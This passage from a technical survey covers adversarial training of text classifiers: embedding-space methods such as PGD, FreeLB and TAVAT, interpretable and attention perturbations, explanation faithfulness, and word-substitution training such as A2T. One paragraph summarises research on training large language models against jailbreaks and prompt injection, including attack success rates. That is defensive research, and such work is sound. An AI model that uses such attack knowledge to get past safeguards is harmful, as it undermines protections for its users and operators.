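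Sato and colleagues looked for the word whose direction best matched each of these perturbations in trained models. For "practise", the best match was "UNFORTUNETELY", because the perturbations barely pointed towards any word. Their method only allows perturbations in the directions of real words.

### Taking several steps

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, searches the ball more thoroughly by taking several smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. With perturbation $\delta_t$ after $t$ steps and step size $\alpha$,

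$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon}\left( \delta_t + \alpha \, \frac{g(\delta_t)}{\lVert g(\delta_t) \rVert} \right).$$

The projection $\Pi$ leaves the perturbation unchanged if it is inside the ball and otherwise shrinks it to length $\varepsilon$. Suppose the attacker moves only the vector for "great", with $\varepsilon = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.4$. The first step lowers the logit from 1.8 to 0.54. The second step would make the perturbation 0.8 long, so the projection shrinks it to 0.6, and the logit becomes −0.10.

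PGD handles the inner maximisation in the min-max formula. For the outer minimisation, Mądry and colleagues rely on Danskin's theorem. Under this theorem, the gradient of a smooth loss at the worst perturbation is a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. The developer can therefore find a bad perturbation, hold it fixed and update the parameters as usual. PGD may not find the worst perturbation in a neural network, so this is an approximation.

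The extra steps are expensive. Ordinary training needs one forward and backward pass through the network per update, and each PGD step adds another.

### FreeLB: reusing the gradients

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, reduced the waste. When a program computes the gradient for the embeddings, it can get the gradient for the model's parameters at almost no extra cost. Standard PGD training discards the parameter gradients from the intermediate steps. FreeLB, short for "free large-batch", keeps them:

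1. Start with a small random perturbation.
2. Run the model on the perturbed embeddings and compute both gradients.
3. Add the parameter gradient to a running average, and use the embedding gradient to take a PGD step.
4. After $K$ rounds, update the parameters once, using the average.

This approximately solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \left[ \frac{1}{K} \sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \max_{\delta_t \in \mathcal{I}_t} L(\theta, s + \delta_t, y) \right],$$

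where $\mathcal{I}_t$ is the part of the ball that the search can reach in $t$ steps. The model in effect trains on $K$ versions of each text, from mildly to strongly perturbed. An earlier method, FreeAT, updated the parameters after every step, so each new perturbation was based on a slightly outdated model.

The first of the $K$ versions contains only the random starting noise. Zhu and colleagues used $K = 2$ for several tasks, including sentiment classification on SST-2, so half of the training signal came from noise and half from a single gradient step.

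Dropout also complicates the search, because it randomly switches off parts of the network during training. If different parts are off at each step, the search attacks a slightly different network every time. Keeping the same parts off for all $K$ steps raised the score on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, from 87.1 to 88.1.

Zhu and colleagues, like Miyato and colleagues, were interested in accuracy on ordinary text. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, by as much as 15% on ImageNet, but it raised accuracy on text. The table shows median scores from five runs of RoBERTa-large, as reported in *FreeLB*. CoLA tests whether a sentence is grammatical, and MRPC tests whether two sentences mean the same thing. CoLA's score is a correlation, and the others are accuracies.

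| Training (training examples) | RTE (2,500) | MRPC (3,700) | CoLA (8,500) | SST-2 (67,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6 | 90.7 | 67.6 | 96.6 |
| PGD | 87.4 | 90.9 | 69.7 | 96.4 |
| FreeAT | 86.7 | 90.7 | 68.8 | 96.1 |
| FreeLB | 88.1 | 91.4 | 71.1 | 96.8 |

On GLUE, a benchmark that combines these and other language tasks, FreeLB raised BERT's overall test score from 78.3 to 79.4, and RoBERTa's from 88.5 to 88.8. The size of the gain on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, depends on the baseline. FreeLB's accuracy on the development set was 78.8%, 1.25 points above Zhu and colleagues' own RoBERTa baseline but only 0.4 above the figure RoBERTa's developers had published. On the test set, a single FreeLB model scored 72.2%, against 72.1% for ordinary RoBERTa.

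Zhu and colleagues also measured robustness inside the ball, using a 2,000-step PGD search to find how far the loss could rise. On RTE, the median rise was 0.00051 after ordinary training, 0.00047 after PGD and 0.00030 after FreeLB. They call an attacker who changes vectors strictly stronger than one who changes text, because the first can use vectors that no word has. That is true only if the ball also contains every replacement the second could make, and in the invented classifier, a ball of radius 0.6 leaves out "fine".

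### Giving each word its own limit

FreeLB starts each search from random noise and limits the perturbation of the text as a whole. Li and Qiu (2020), in *TAVAT*, argued that both choices ignore the differences between words. Their method, token-aware virtual adversarial training, keeps a table with one perturbation for every token in the vocabulary. When a token appears again in another text, the search starts from its stored perturbation and saves the new one afterwards. The method also scales each token's perturbation by

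$$n^i = \frac{\lVert \eta^i \rVert}{\max_j \lVert \eta^j \rVert},$$

where $\eta^i$ is the current perturbation of token $i$. Tokens with the largest perturbations keep their full size, and the others shrink. The name is slightly misleading, because the training uses the correct labels. The perturbations are "virtual" only in the sense that they don't correspond to words.

Li and Qiu's abstract reports that BERT's GLUE score rose from 78.3 to 80.9, but the main text gives the starting score as 79.3. Averaging the eight tasks in their test results gives 80.0 for BERT, 81.2 for FreeLB and 81.5 for the token-aware method, a gain of about 1.5 points over ordinary training and 0.4 over FreeLB. The difference was larger on small development sets such as RTE, where BERT scored 63.5, FreeLB 70.0 and the token-aware method 74.0.

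The table of perturbations was useful by itself. When Li and Qiu added it to BERT's original embeddings and trained the model without adversarial steps, the RTE score was 72.0. It was still 69.0 when the table came from training on MRPC. Much of the benefit on RTE may therefore come from better starting embeddings, which would explain why accuracy on ordinary text improved much more than robustness. Against TextFooler, accuracy on IMDB rose only from 13.6% to 15.8%.

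### Cost compared with altering words

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues found in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (2022) that adversarial training takes much less time with embedding perturbations than with word substitutions. Fine-tuning BERT on IMDB took 79 minutes normally, 158 with PGD on the embeddings and about 1,600 with A2T, which searches for new word substitutions during training. PGD raised clean accuracy from 93.5% to 93.8%, while A2T lowered it to 92.6%. On Yelp reviews, which neither model had trained on, the PGD model scored 92.1% and the A2T model 90.0%.

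The trade-off was that the models trained on embedding perturbations were the least robust to word substitutions overall. But Altinisik and colleagues limited the perturbations to a length of 0.003, far smaller than the 0.15 to 0.6 that Zhu and colleagues used on most GLUE tasks. In tests by Li and colleagues, FreeLB++, a variant that does not limit the size of the perturbation, outperformed several newer defences. This is consistent with the idea that a larger region is more likely to include the words an attacker would use.

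### Uses in larger language models

Developers now use embedding perturbations to train large language models against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model do something it should refuse. The main reason is again that these perturbations take less computation. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes generating actual attack prompts during training as often impractical. MixAT, a 2025 method, combines embedding perturbations with some real prompts to get closer to what an attacker would submit. Other researchers also perturb the model's inner layers, according to *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026). *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers some theory on why training in the embedding space should help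 against real prompts, but its analysis uses a simplified, linear form of the model.

Recent experiments give mixed results. *SecPO* (2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model processes. The researchers replaced the attack words with ten adjustable vectors, starting from the embeddings of common words such as "the", and tried six ways of training Llama 3.1 8B against them. After this training, attacks succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on a fixed set of attack texts.

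Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, applied FreeLB to Llama 3 8B. Clean accuracy rose by 3 to 30 points on all four of their main datasets. Under character and word attacks, accuracy rose from 24% to 67% on the fact-checking dataset FEVER but fell from 48% to 22% on CommonsenseQA. Abouzaid and colleagues blame the inconsistency on the mismatch between continuous perturbations and attacks that change actual tokens. Readers should treat these results with some caution, because on one dataset, HotpotQA, the undefended model scored 51% under attack and only 44% without it. The largest gains in clean accuracy are also many times larger than those in earlier GLUE tests, so differences in fine-tuning may account for part of them.

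## Restricting perturbations to directions that point at real words

An embedding-space perturbation usually doesn't point toward any particular word, so a developer can't tell from it which change to the text would hurt the model's predictions. In 2018, Sato and colleagues tried to fix this by building each perturbation from directions that lead from one word to another. They called the method iAdvT-Text, short for interpretable adversarial training, and named the version that also learns from unlabelled text iVAT-Text. Models trained this way were usually at least as accurate as models trained with unrestricted perturbations, but it is more doubtful that the method makes anything interpretable.

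### A weighted sum of directions

Let $w^{(t)}$ be the embedding of the $t$-th word in a text, and $w_k$ the embedding of word $k$ in the vocabulary. The direction from one to the other is a vector of length one:

$$d_k^{(t)} = \frac{w_k - w^{(t)}}{\lVert w_k - w^{(t)} \rVert_2}$$

The perturbation of the $t$-th word is a weighted sum of such directions:

$$r^{(t)} = \sum_k \alpha_k^{(t)} d_k^{(t)}$$

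Training looks for the weights $\alpha$ that raise the loss most, subject to a limit $\varepsilon$ on the length of all the text's weights taken together as one vector. As in unrestricted training, a single gradient step gives an approximate answer:

$$\alpha^{(t)} = \varepsilon \, \frac{g^{(t)}}{\lVert g \rVert_2}, \qquad g^{(t)} = \nabla_{\alpha^{(t)}} L$$

If the weights start at zero, the gradient for $\alpha_k^{(t)}$ is the rate at which the loss rises as the word's vector moves towards word $k$. iVAT-Text restricts the perturbations of virtual adversarial training in the same way.

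Computing the directions between all pairs of words would take too long, so Sato and colleagues used only the ten nearest neighbours of each word. They describe this as an approximation, but it accounts for most of the restriction on the perturbations. Their embeddings have 256 dimensions and a vocabulary has tens of thousands of words, so a weighted sum of the directions to every word could produce practically any perturbation. With only ten neighbours, each word's perturbation is confined to a subspace of at most ten dimensions.

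In the invented classifier, "great" has two neighbours, "fine" and "terrific". The gradient of the loss for "a great film" is +0.38 along the direction to "fine" and −0.32 along the direction to "terrific". "Fine" therefore gets the largest weight, and the perturbation can be read as "replace great with fine". TextFooler would find the same substitution, and it flips the classifier's answer.

### Accuracy on unaltered text

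Sato and colleagues expected the restriction to cost some accuracy. These are their error rates on unaltered test texts:

| Training | IMDB | Elec | RCV1 | Rotten Tomatoes | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.05% | 6.24% | 12.01% | 17.36% | 0.94% |
| Adversarial, unrestricted | 6.12% | 5.94% | 10.93% | 15.84% | 0.92% |
| Adversarial, restricted | 6.08% | 5.58% | 10.07% | 14.24% | 0.99% |
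| Virtual adversarial, unrestricted | 5.69% | 5.66% | 11.80% | 14.26% | 0.91% |
| Virtual adversarial, restricted | 5.66% | 5.18% | 11.68% | 14.12% | 0.93% |

The difference on IMDB between 6.12% and 6.08% is 10 reviews out of 25,000. Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, reran both methods with an adapted version of the same code and got 6.42% for each. The drop from 15.84% to 14.24% on Rotten Tomatoes is only 17 sentences in a test set of 1,066, so it could be chance. Elec and RCV1 have much bigger test sets and give better evidence of a gain, but the RCV1 models were weak to begin with. Sato and colleagues lacked the resources for large-scale pretraining on RCV1 and DBpedia, and even their best RCV1 result is worse than the 7.40% that Miyato and colleagues got with ordinary training. On DBpedia, restricted adversarial training did slightly worse than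 no adversarial training at all.

Sato and colleagues also tried simpler versions on IMDB. Moving each word towards a randomly chosen neighbour gave an error of 6.69%, barely better than the 6.74% from random noise. Using only the best direction gave 6.64%. That version would be the easiest to read as a word substitution, but it produced less than half the improvement of the full weighted sum.

The method also worked on a different kind of task, in which a model marks the ungrammatical words in sentences by learners of English. The score, $F_{0.5}$, combines the share of marked words that are errors with the share of errors the model marks, and gives the first more weight. It was 39.21 after ordinary training, 42.28 after unrestricted adversarial training and 42.26 after restricted adversarial training.

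### Reading a perturbation as a word

Sato and colleagues displayed each perturbation as the neighbouring word with the largest weight. For "better" in a positive review, this was "worse". For "practise" in a learner's sentence, it was "play", the word the learner should have used, whereas the unrestricted perturbation had pointed to "UNFORTUNETELY".

Sato and colleagues also turned perturbations into texts by taking the word with the largest perturbation and replacing it with the word that the perturbation pointed to. One review began "There is really but one thing to say about this sorry movie". Changing "this" to "that" made the classifier rate it positive. In "thank you for having choose such good places", changing "choose" to "choosing" made the grammar model miss the error, although the phrase is still wrong. Both are real adversarial examples, because the correct answer stays the same.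 But the paper shows only four such texts and gives no success rate, so it is unclear how often these replacements would cause a mistake.

The name can also be a poor description of the perturbation. A weight can be negative, which moves the vector away from a word, but the display doesn't show this. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the weights for "great" are 0.15 for "fine" and −0.13 for "terrific". Together they lower the logit of "a great film" from 1.8 to 1.1. About two fifths of that drop comes from moving away from "terrific", and that movement doesn't correspond to any substitution. If "terrific" were the only neighbour, its negative weight would be the largest, so the display would show "terrific" even though inserting it makes the classifier more confident. Later methods that keep a word inside the convex hull of its synonyms (the set of their weighted averages) don't allow negative weights.

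Moving a word's vector by a sum of directions also doesn't normally take it to another word's vector. In the example, "great" moves from (1.0, 0.5) to about (0.74, 0.41), and the nearest word is still "great". Barham and Feizi found that in trained models, at the settings that gave the best accuracy, perturbed vectors also tended to stay closer to the original word than to any other. "Replace better with worse" therefore describes the direction in which the vector moved, and the classifier did not train on a review containing "worse".

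The change from "better" to "worse" can also alter the correct label, so that the model trains on a wrong label, as it does with wrongly labelled adversarial texts. Because the perturbation is displayed as a word, a developer who sees "worse" can tell that the label may be wrong. An unrestricted perturbation could also alter the correct label without anyone noticing.

Goyal and colleagues count controlling the perturbation's direction as a category of defence. But Sato and colleagues did not test their models against TextFooler-style substitutions, misspellings or any other outside attack. Their results show better accuracy on ordinary text, and it is an open question whether these classifiers are harder to fool.

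### Fewer words, one neighbour each

Barham and Feizi wanted perturbations that could be read more literally. Their method, sparse projected gradient descent, has three steps:

1. Compute the unrestricted perturbation $r_i$ of every word.
2. Among the word's 15 nearest neighbours, find the direction $u_i^*$ with the highest cosine similarity to $r_i$, and keep only the part of the perturbation that lies along it.
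3. Keep the largest perturbations in the text and set the others to zero.

The second step is a projection:

$$\hat{r}_i = (r_i \cdot u_i^*) \, u_i^*$$

For "great", the unrestricted perturbation has a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the direction to "fine". The restriction turns a perturbation of length 0.4 into a move of 0.34 straight towards "fine", and the direction to "terrific" isn't used. This time "replace great with fine" describes the whole perturbation, though the vector moves only about two fifths of the way to "fine".

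The method worked best with 75% of the perturbations set to zero. Its error on IMDB was 6.46%, compared with 6.42% for each of the two earlier methods and 7.31% for the same model without adversarial training. Each figure is the best of at least five runs. Surprisingly, the method did this well with one direction per word, whereas Sato and colleagues lost most of the benefit when they used only one. The difference could be due to how the direction was chosen, the step size, or the fact that Sato and colleagues perturbed every word.

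Barham and Feizi measured how natural the perturbed texts were by their perplexity under a language model trained on film reviews. Perplexity is lower when the model predicts a text better. It was 117.9 for the original reviews, 122.5 after unrestricted perturbations, 123.9 after iAdvT-Text and 119.0 after the sparse method. iAdvT-Text was designed to be interpretable, but it produced the least natural texts. Barham and Feizi suspect this is because it puts no sparsity constraint on the weights and needs larger perturbations to reach the same accuracy.

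The sparse method's advantage may come from changing fewer words. It raised perplexity by 1.1, about a quarter of the 4.6 for unrestricted perturbations, and according to the published algorithm it changes a quarter of the words. That would make each changed word about as unnatural as one changed by an unrestricted perturbation. However, one sentence in the paper implies that only the smallest quarter of the perturbations are set to zero, in which case the method would change three quarters of the words.

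Barham and Feizi conclude that more realistic adversarial examples make better training material. Accuracy did improve with more zeros, but their three methods differ by only 0.04 points in error despite differing a good deal in perplexity. That doesn't support the claim. They judged readability from examples rather than by asking readers, and they tested no outside attacks.

### Perturbing attention instead of words

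So far "interpretable" has meant that a person can put the perturbation into words. It can also mean that a person can see which words a prediction depends on. Kitada and Iyatomi (2020), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, aimed for this second kind of interpretability by perturbing the model's attention.

Kitada and Iyatomi's classifiers are LSTMs that compute a score $\tilde{a}_t$ for each word. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights $a_t$, and the model bases its prediction on $\sum_t a_t h_t$, where $h_t$ is the LSTM's state at word $t$. The weights often disagree with other measures of a word's importance, and small changes can disturb them, even though people often treat a large weight as a sign that the word mattered. Kitada and Iyatomi therefore trained against the worst small perturbation of the scores, which they found with the same single gradient step as for word vectors.

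A second version, Attention iAT, adapts Sato and colleagues' method by replacing the directions between words with the differences $\tilde{a}_t - \tilde{a}_k$ between one word's attention score and the scores of the other words in the text. It scales each word's list of differences to length one, so the perturbation is strong even when the model hardly distinguishes between the words. The model has to learn clearer differences in attention to overcome it.

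The table gives their results on two sets of film reviews. F1 measures classification performance, and the correlation is between the attention weights and word importance calculated from gradients.

| Training | SST: F1 | SST: correlation | IMDB: F1 | IMDB: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.27% | 0.652 | 88.77% | 0.788 |
| Word vectors, unrestricted | 79.61% | 0.647 | 89.65% | 0.838 |
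| Word vectors, restricted | 79.57% | 0.643 | 89.64% | 0.839 |
| Attention, random noise | 81.90% | 0.531 | 89.79% | 0.628 |
| Attention, adversarial | 81.72% | 0.852 | 90.00% | 0.819 |
| Attention iAT | 82.20% | 0.876 | 90.21% | 0.861 |

Random noise accounts for most of the gain in F1 but lowers the correlation, so the choice of direction matters for the correlation. On all ten datasets, training the word vectors with Sato and colleagues' restriction gave correlations within 0.004 of those from unrestricted training. The restriction made the perturbations easier to name but barely changed this measure of the model's own interpretability. Kitada and Iyatomi draw the same distinction in a follow-up, *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2021).

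A high correlation shows that two measures of importance agree, but both could be wrong. For example, gradients can't rank the words of "a great film" in the invented classifier. The follow-up also gives the correlation for ordinary training on SST as 0.852, while the first paper gives 0.652. The figures for IMDB and AG News are the same in both papers. The 0.852 is probably an error, since it is also the figure for adversarial attention. If it were correct, the basic attention method would not have improved the correlation on SST.

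The follow-up, which uses virtual adversarial training, also compared attention with passages that people had marked as the reasons for a film review's rating. Word-level F1, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.097 after ordinary training, 0.100 with virtual adversarial training on word vectors, 0.102 with Sato and colleagues' restriction, and 0.128 with the new version of Attention iAT. A BERT system trained on the human markings scored 0.145. The attention method clearly improved agreement, but from a very low starting point. An explanation that matches people's reasons may still be wrong about the model, which may reach its answer in a way no person would. Kitada and Iyatomi used only recurrent models in both papers, so it is unclear whether the results hold for BERT, which uses attention in every layer.

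### Whether explanations become more faithful

Adversarial training often makes image models' features easier for people to interpret, but *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that this does not hold for all kinds of data and that explanations can even become less faithful to how the model reached its prediction. The main tests on text used other kinds of adversarial training, so they are only indirect evidence about restricted perturbations.

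The most encouraging result is from *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021), where training on word substitutions made explanations of BERT's predictions score higher for faithfulness. The researchers explained 1,000 predictions per dataset with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's answers on altered copies of a text. They then deleted up to ten of the words LIME ranked highest and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell, counting a bigger fall as a more faithful explanation. BERT's score rose from 7.78 to 10.74 on IMDB, but only from 33.43 to 34.25 on MR and from 12.78 to 13.18 on Yelp. RoBERTa's scores were close to zero with or without the training.

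Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, ran a larger test with 32 adversarially trained models, one for each combination of BERT or RoBERTa, four datasets and four attacks, including DeepWordBug and TextFooler. They masked words in order of importance until the prediction changed, and defined

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \text{average share of the text masked before the prediction changes}.$$

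In an invented example, masking "great" in "a great film" is enough to change the classifier's prediction. This masks a third of the text, so the fidelity is 0.67. The next table shows fidelity on unaltered text as a percentage, with the range across the four attacks used in training.

| Dataset | BERT, before | BERT, after | RoBERTa, before | RoBERTa, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 49.1 | 45.4–49.9 | 45.5 | 42.0–49.2 |
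| Tweets on climate change | 67.8 | 65.8–69.4 | 72.2 | 68.8–72.4 |
| Wikipedia comments, toxicity | 30.4 | 41.2–64.3 | 11.8 | 28.0–61.3 |
| Civil Comments, toxicity | 10.3 | 32.1–80.5 | 5.0 | 60.3–86.9 |

Crothers and colleagues conclude that adversarial training has no consistent effect, but in their figures fidelity rose for all 16 models trained to detect toxic comments and moved by less than four points for the others. The rise doesn't mean that the explanations improved. About 91% of the Wikipedia comments are not toxic, and removing words from a harmless comment should rarely make it toxic. Before adversarial training, RoBERTa's prediction stayed the same on 86% of the Wikipedia comments however many words were masked, so it received a low fidelity score for mostly sensible behaviour.

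Masking important words resembles an adversarial attack, so a model that resists masking scores worse. Heavily masked texts are also unlike the training data, which makes the model's answers erratic. In one positive review containing the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words", masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered the model's confidence from 99.1% to 71.7%. Masking more words raised it to 94.8%. The explanation had found words that mattered, but it received the worst possible score because the prediction never changed.

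Crothers and colleagues therefore advise against using masking to compare different models, as the earlier study did to reach its positive result. The same objection applies to *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023), which reports better scores on six datasets after combining virtual adversarial training on embeddings with two other techniques. One of these trains the model's attention to match an explanation method's word scores, so the improvement can't be credited to the adversarial training alone.

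Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, argue that a robust model should give the same answer to a text before and after an attack, and for the same reasons. They trained four kinds of model on four datasets with texts from TextFooler or PWWS, and compared how explanations ranked the words in each text before and after an attack. Agreement between the rankings rose in 14 of the 32 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in six. For BERT on AG's News, training on TextFooler's texts raised accuracy under attack from 11.8% to 30.7%, but the model's apparent reasons became less stable, with agreement between the rankings falling from 0.39 to 0.25.

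Chen and Ji's method, FLAT, learns an importance score $\phi$ between 0 and 1 for every word in the vocabulary. It adds a penalty of $|\phi_x - \phi_{x'}|$ whenever an attack replaces $x$ with $x'$, so that the model gives a word and its substitute similar importance. FLAT raised the agreement above the ordinary model's in all 32 cases. For BERT on AG's News, agreement reached 0.45 and accuracy under attack was 32.3%.

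However, stable explanations aren't necessarily faithful. When an attack changes the model's answer, the basis for that answer has presumably changed too, and Manna and Sett (2024) argue in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* that a faithful explanation should then change as well. Most of Chen and Ji's attacks on BERT did change the answer, so part of the low agreement they measured could come from faithful explanations.

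## Training on word substitutions: A2T and synonym-set methods

An attacker who replaces words produces real text, such as "a fine film" in place of "a great film", so the most direct form of adversarial training uses texts of the same kind. Finding them requires a separate search for every training text, which is slow. Some researchers have made the search faster, and others have replaced it with a gradient search over mixtures of a word and its synonyms. Both approaches need a source of replacement words, and the mixture methods look much better when the attacker uses the same source.

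### Generating the texts once or throughout training

In *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, Ivgi and Berant (2021) distinguish two ways of training on adversarial texts. In offline augmentation, the developer generates the altered texts once, before retraining, as Gao and colleagues did against DeepWordBug. In online augmentation, the developer attacks the current model at every training step, and half of each batch is altered text. The attack can then target the model's weak points as they change.

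The online version is slow because TextFooler and similar attacks query the model once for each word and again for each candidate replacement. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi timed TextFooler at 17,268 seconds for 1,000 IMDB reviews. At that speed, one pass over their 20,000 training reviews would take four days, and online training repeats this every epoch. TextFooler's sentence encoder also takes up to 9 GB of graphics memory, which is also needed to train the model.

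### How A2T reduces the cost

Yoo and Qi's method, A2T ("Attacking to Training"), combines a faster attack with a schedule for using it. The attack ranks words by the size of the gradient at their embeddings:

$$I(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} L(\theta, x, y) \rVert_1$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of word $x_i$, and the norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates. Scoring every word in the text takes one forward and one backward pass.

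Gradients ranked words poorly for DeepWordBug, but a poor ranking probably does less harm in A2T because it tests the candidate replacements for each word on the model before choosing one.

A2T takes up to 20 candidates per word from synonym-adjusted vectors like TextFooler's. Each candidate must have the same part of speech as the original word and a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.8. The attack may replace at most 10% of the words, and the altered text must have a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original, as measured with DistilBERT. This smaller version of BERT needs about a tenth of the memory of TextFooler's encoder. A2T attacked 1,000 reviews in 5,988 seconds. Changing only TextFooler's ranking method reduced its time to 8,760 seconds, so the ranking accounts for about three quarters of the time saved.

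A2T trains normally for one epoch and then adversarially for three. Before each adversarial epoch, it attacks training texts in random order, with up to 200 queries per text, until the number of successful attacks equals 20% of the training set. The altered texts are new in each epoch but don't change within it, which puts A2T between the offline and fully online versions. In a test on IMDB, 20% gave a more robust model than larger shares.

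Training remains slow. Altinisik and colleagues' timings on IMDB put A2T at about 20 times the length of ordinary fine-tuning.

### What A2T protects against

Yoo and Qi trained BERT and RoBERTa on four datasets and attacked 1,000 test texts from each. These are the attack success rates against BERT, before and after A2T training:

| Attack | Source of new words | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
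| A2T | Synonym-adjusted vectors | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| TextFooler | Synonym-adjusted vectors | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| Particle swarm | HowNet | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |
| BAE | BERT | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |

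The training worked well against A2T itself. It also lowered the success rates of the other attacks in almost every case, as Yoo and Qi emphasise, but outside IMDB most reductions were small. TextFooler still succeeded on 90.6% of MR texts. A likely reason is that its looser limits let it make changes that A2T never made during training. A different word source can't explain the result, because both attacks take their words from the same kind of vectors.

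Yoo and Qi also tested the retrained BERT on 1,000 altered texts that had fooled the ordinary BERT. On IMDB, it classified 94.0% of the TextFooler texts among these correctly, but a new TextFooler attack against the retrained model succeeded 66.0% of the time. Testing a model on stored adversarial texts can therefore make it look far more robust than it is against an attacker who searches for new ones.

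Clean accuracy rose slightly on IMDB (94.0% to 94.5%), MR (85.4% to 85.6%) and Yelp (96.3% to 96.7%), and fell slightly on SNLI (90.3% to 90.2%). The gain isn't dependable, since Altinisik and colleagues measured a drop of about one percentage point on IMDB.

A variant that took its candidates from BERT did worse. It lowered clean accuracy to 93.1% on IMDB and 87.9% on SNLI, and raised TextFooler's success rate on Yelp from 55.9% to 67.7%. Yoo and Qi suspect that BERT's suggestions often changed a text's meaning, so that the model trained on wrong labels.

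Xu and colleagues tested A2T against SP-Attack, their single-word attack. Training BERT with A2T reduced the attack's success rate from 82.7% to 62.7% on AG's News, but training on random word replacements reduced it nearly as much, to 66.2%. For DistilBERT on MR, A2T training raised the attack's success rate from 73.2% to 88.8%.

### Random, offline and online texts compared

Choosing replacements at random takes much less computation than searching for them because it requires no queries to the classifier. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) describes a method that draws new random synonyms in each epoch, so the training set stays the same size. Ivgi and Berant compared training on random, offline and online texts.

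Every method used the same synonyms from Alzantot and colleagues, with the same filters for part of speech, fluency and sentence similarity, and could replace at most 10% of the words. In a check of the labels, graduate students classified 96% of the attacked IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 98% of the originals, so wrong labels are unlikely to explain much of the result on that dataset.

Their own attack uses best-first search, which keeps a queue of altered versions of the text and always continues from the one that gives the lowest classifier confidence in the correct class. Unlike a greedy search, it can return to an earlier version if a promising change leads to no further progress.

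The next table includes BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Robust accuracy is the share of texts that the model still classifies correctly under both TextFooler and best-first search, with 2,000 queries for each attack. Training times are multiples of the time ordinary training takes.

| Training | IMDB: robust accuracy | IMDB: time | BoolQ: robust accuracy | BoolQ: time |
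|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.2% | 1 | 50.0% | 1 |
| FreeLB | 62.5% | 1.8 | 55.8% | 3.9 |
| One random version per text | 50.3% | 1.5 | 52.2% | 2.1 |
| Eight random versions per text | 60.9% | 8.0 | 61.3% | 9.3 |
| TextFooler, offline | 49.0% | 56.1 | 61.5% | 8.6 |
| Best-first, offline | 54.3% | 60.0 | 62.3% | 63.2 |
| TextFooler, online | 67.4% | 58.0 | 65.3% | 28.1 |
| Best-first, online | 78.9% | 270.7 | 68.7% | 215.9 |

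Ivgi and Berant conclude that offline augmentation is a poor choice, because training on several random versions of each text works about as well and takes less computation. Part of that advantage comes from having more altered texts, since the offline methods add at most one per original. With only one random version per text, the result on IMDB is between the two offline results, but on BoolQ it is about ten points below them. Searching for damaging replacements therefore helps on BoolQ, though adding more random texts can make up for not searching.

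Online generation gave the best results on both datasets. With TextFooler on IMDB, it took hardly longer than the offline version and gained 18 points. FreeLB beat both offline versions on IMDB in a small fraction of the time, although Ivgi and Berant describe the search-based methods as dramatically better.

The gains partly carried over to other search methods. The model trained online with TextFooler kept 84.2% accuracy on IMDB against TextFooler and 69.7% against best-first search. The model trained with best-first search kept 81.9% against the genetic attack, compared with 54.1% for the ordinary model. But all of these attacks used the same permitted replacements, and Ivgi and Berant left other sources of replacements to future work.

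### Mixing a word with its synonyms

Instead of choosing one synonym, training can use a weighted average of the vectors for a word and all its synonyms. The possible averages form the convex hull:

$$\mathrm{conv}\,S(u) = \left\{ \sum_j w_j v_j \;:\; w_j \ge 0,\; \sum_j w_j = 1 \right\}$$

Here $S(u)$ is the list of permitted replacements for word $u$, including $u$ itself, and $v_j$ is the vector of the $j$-th word on the list. The hull is the smallest convex region that contains the vectors of all the listed words. Because it is continuous, a gradient can guide the search inside it.

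In the invented classifier, the hull of "great", "fine" and "terrific" is a thin triangle. These are some of the points in it, with the logit that each gives when it replaces "great" in "a great film":

| Weight of "great" | Weight of "fine" | Weight of "terrific" | Vector | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | (1.00, 0.50) | 1.8 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | (0.80, 0.47) | 1.2 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | (0.60, 0.40) | 0.7 |
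| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | (0.28, 0.32) | −0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | (0.20, 0.30) | −0.4 |

The lowest logit in the triangle is −0.4, at "fine", a word the attacker could use. In a ball large enough to include "fine", the lowest logit was about −0.8. Changing the constant in the logit formula from −1 to −0.5 would make the logit positive everywhere in the triangle. In a neural network, the worst point may be inside the hull, so training has to search for it.

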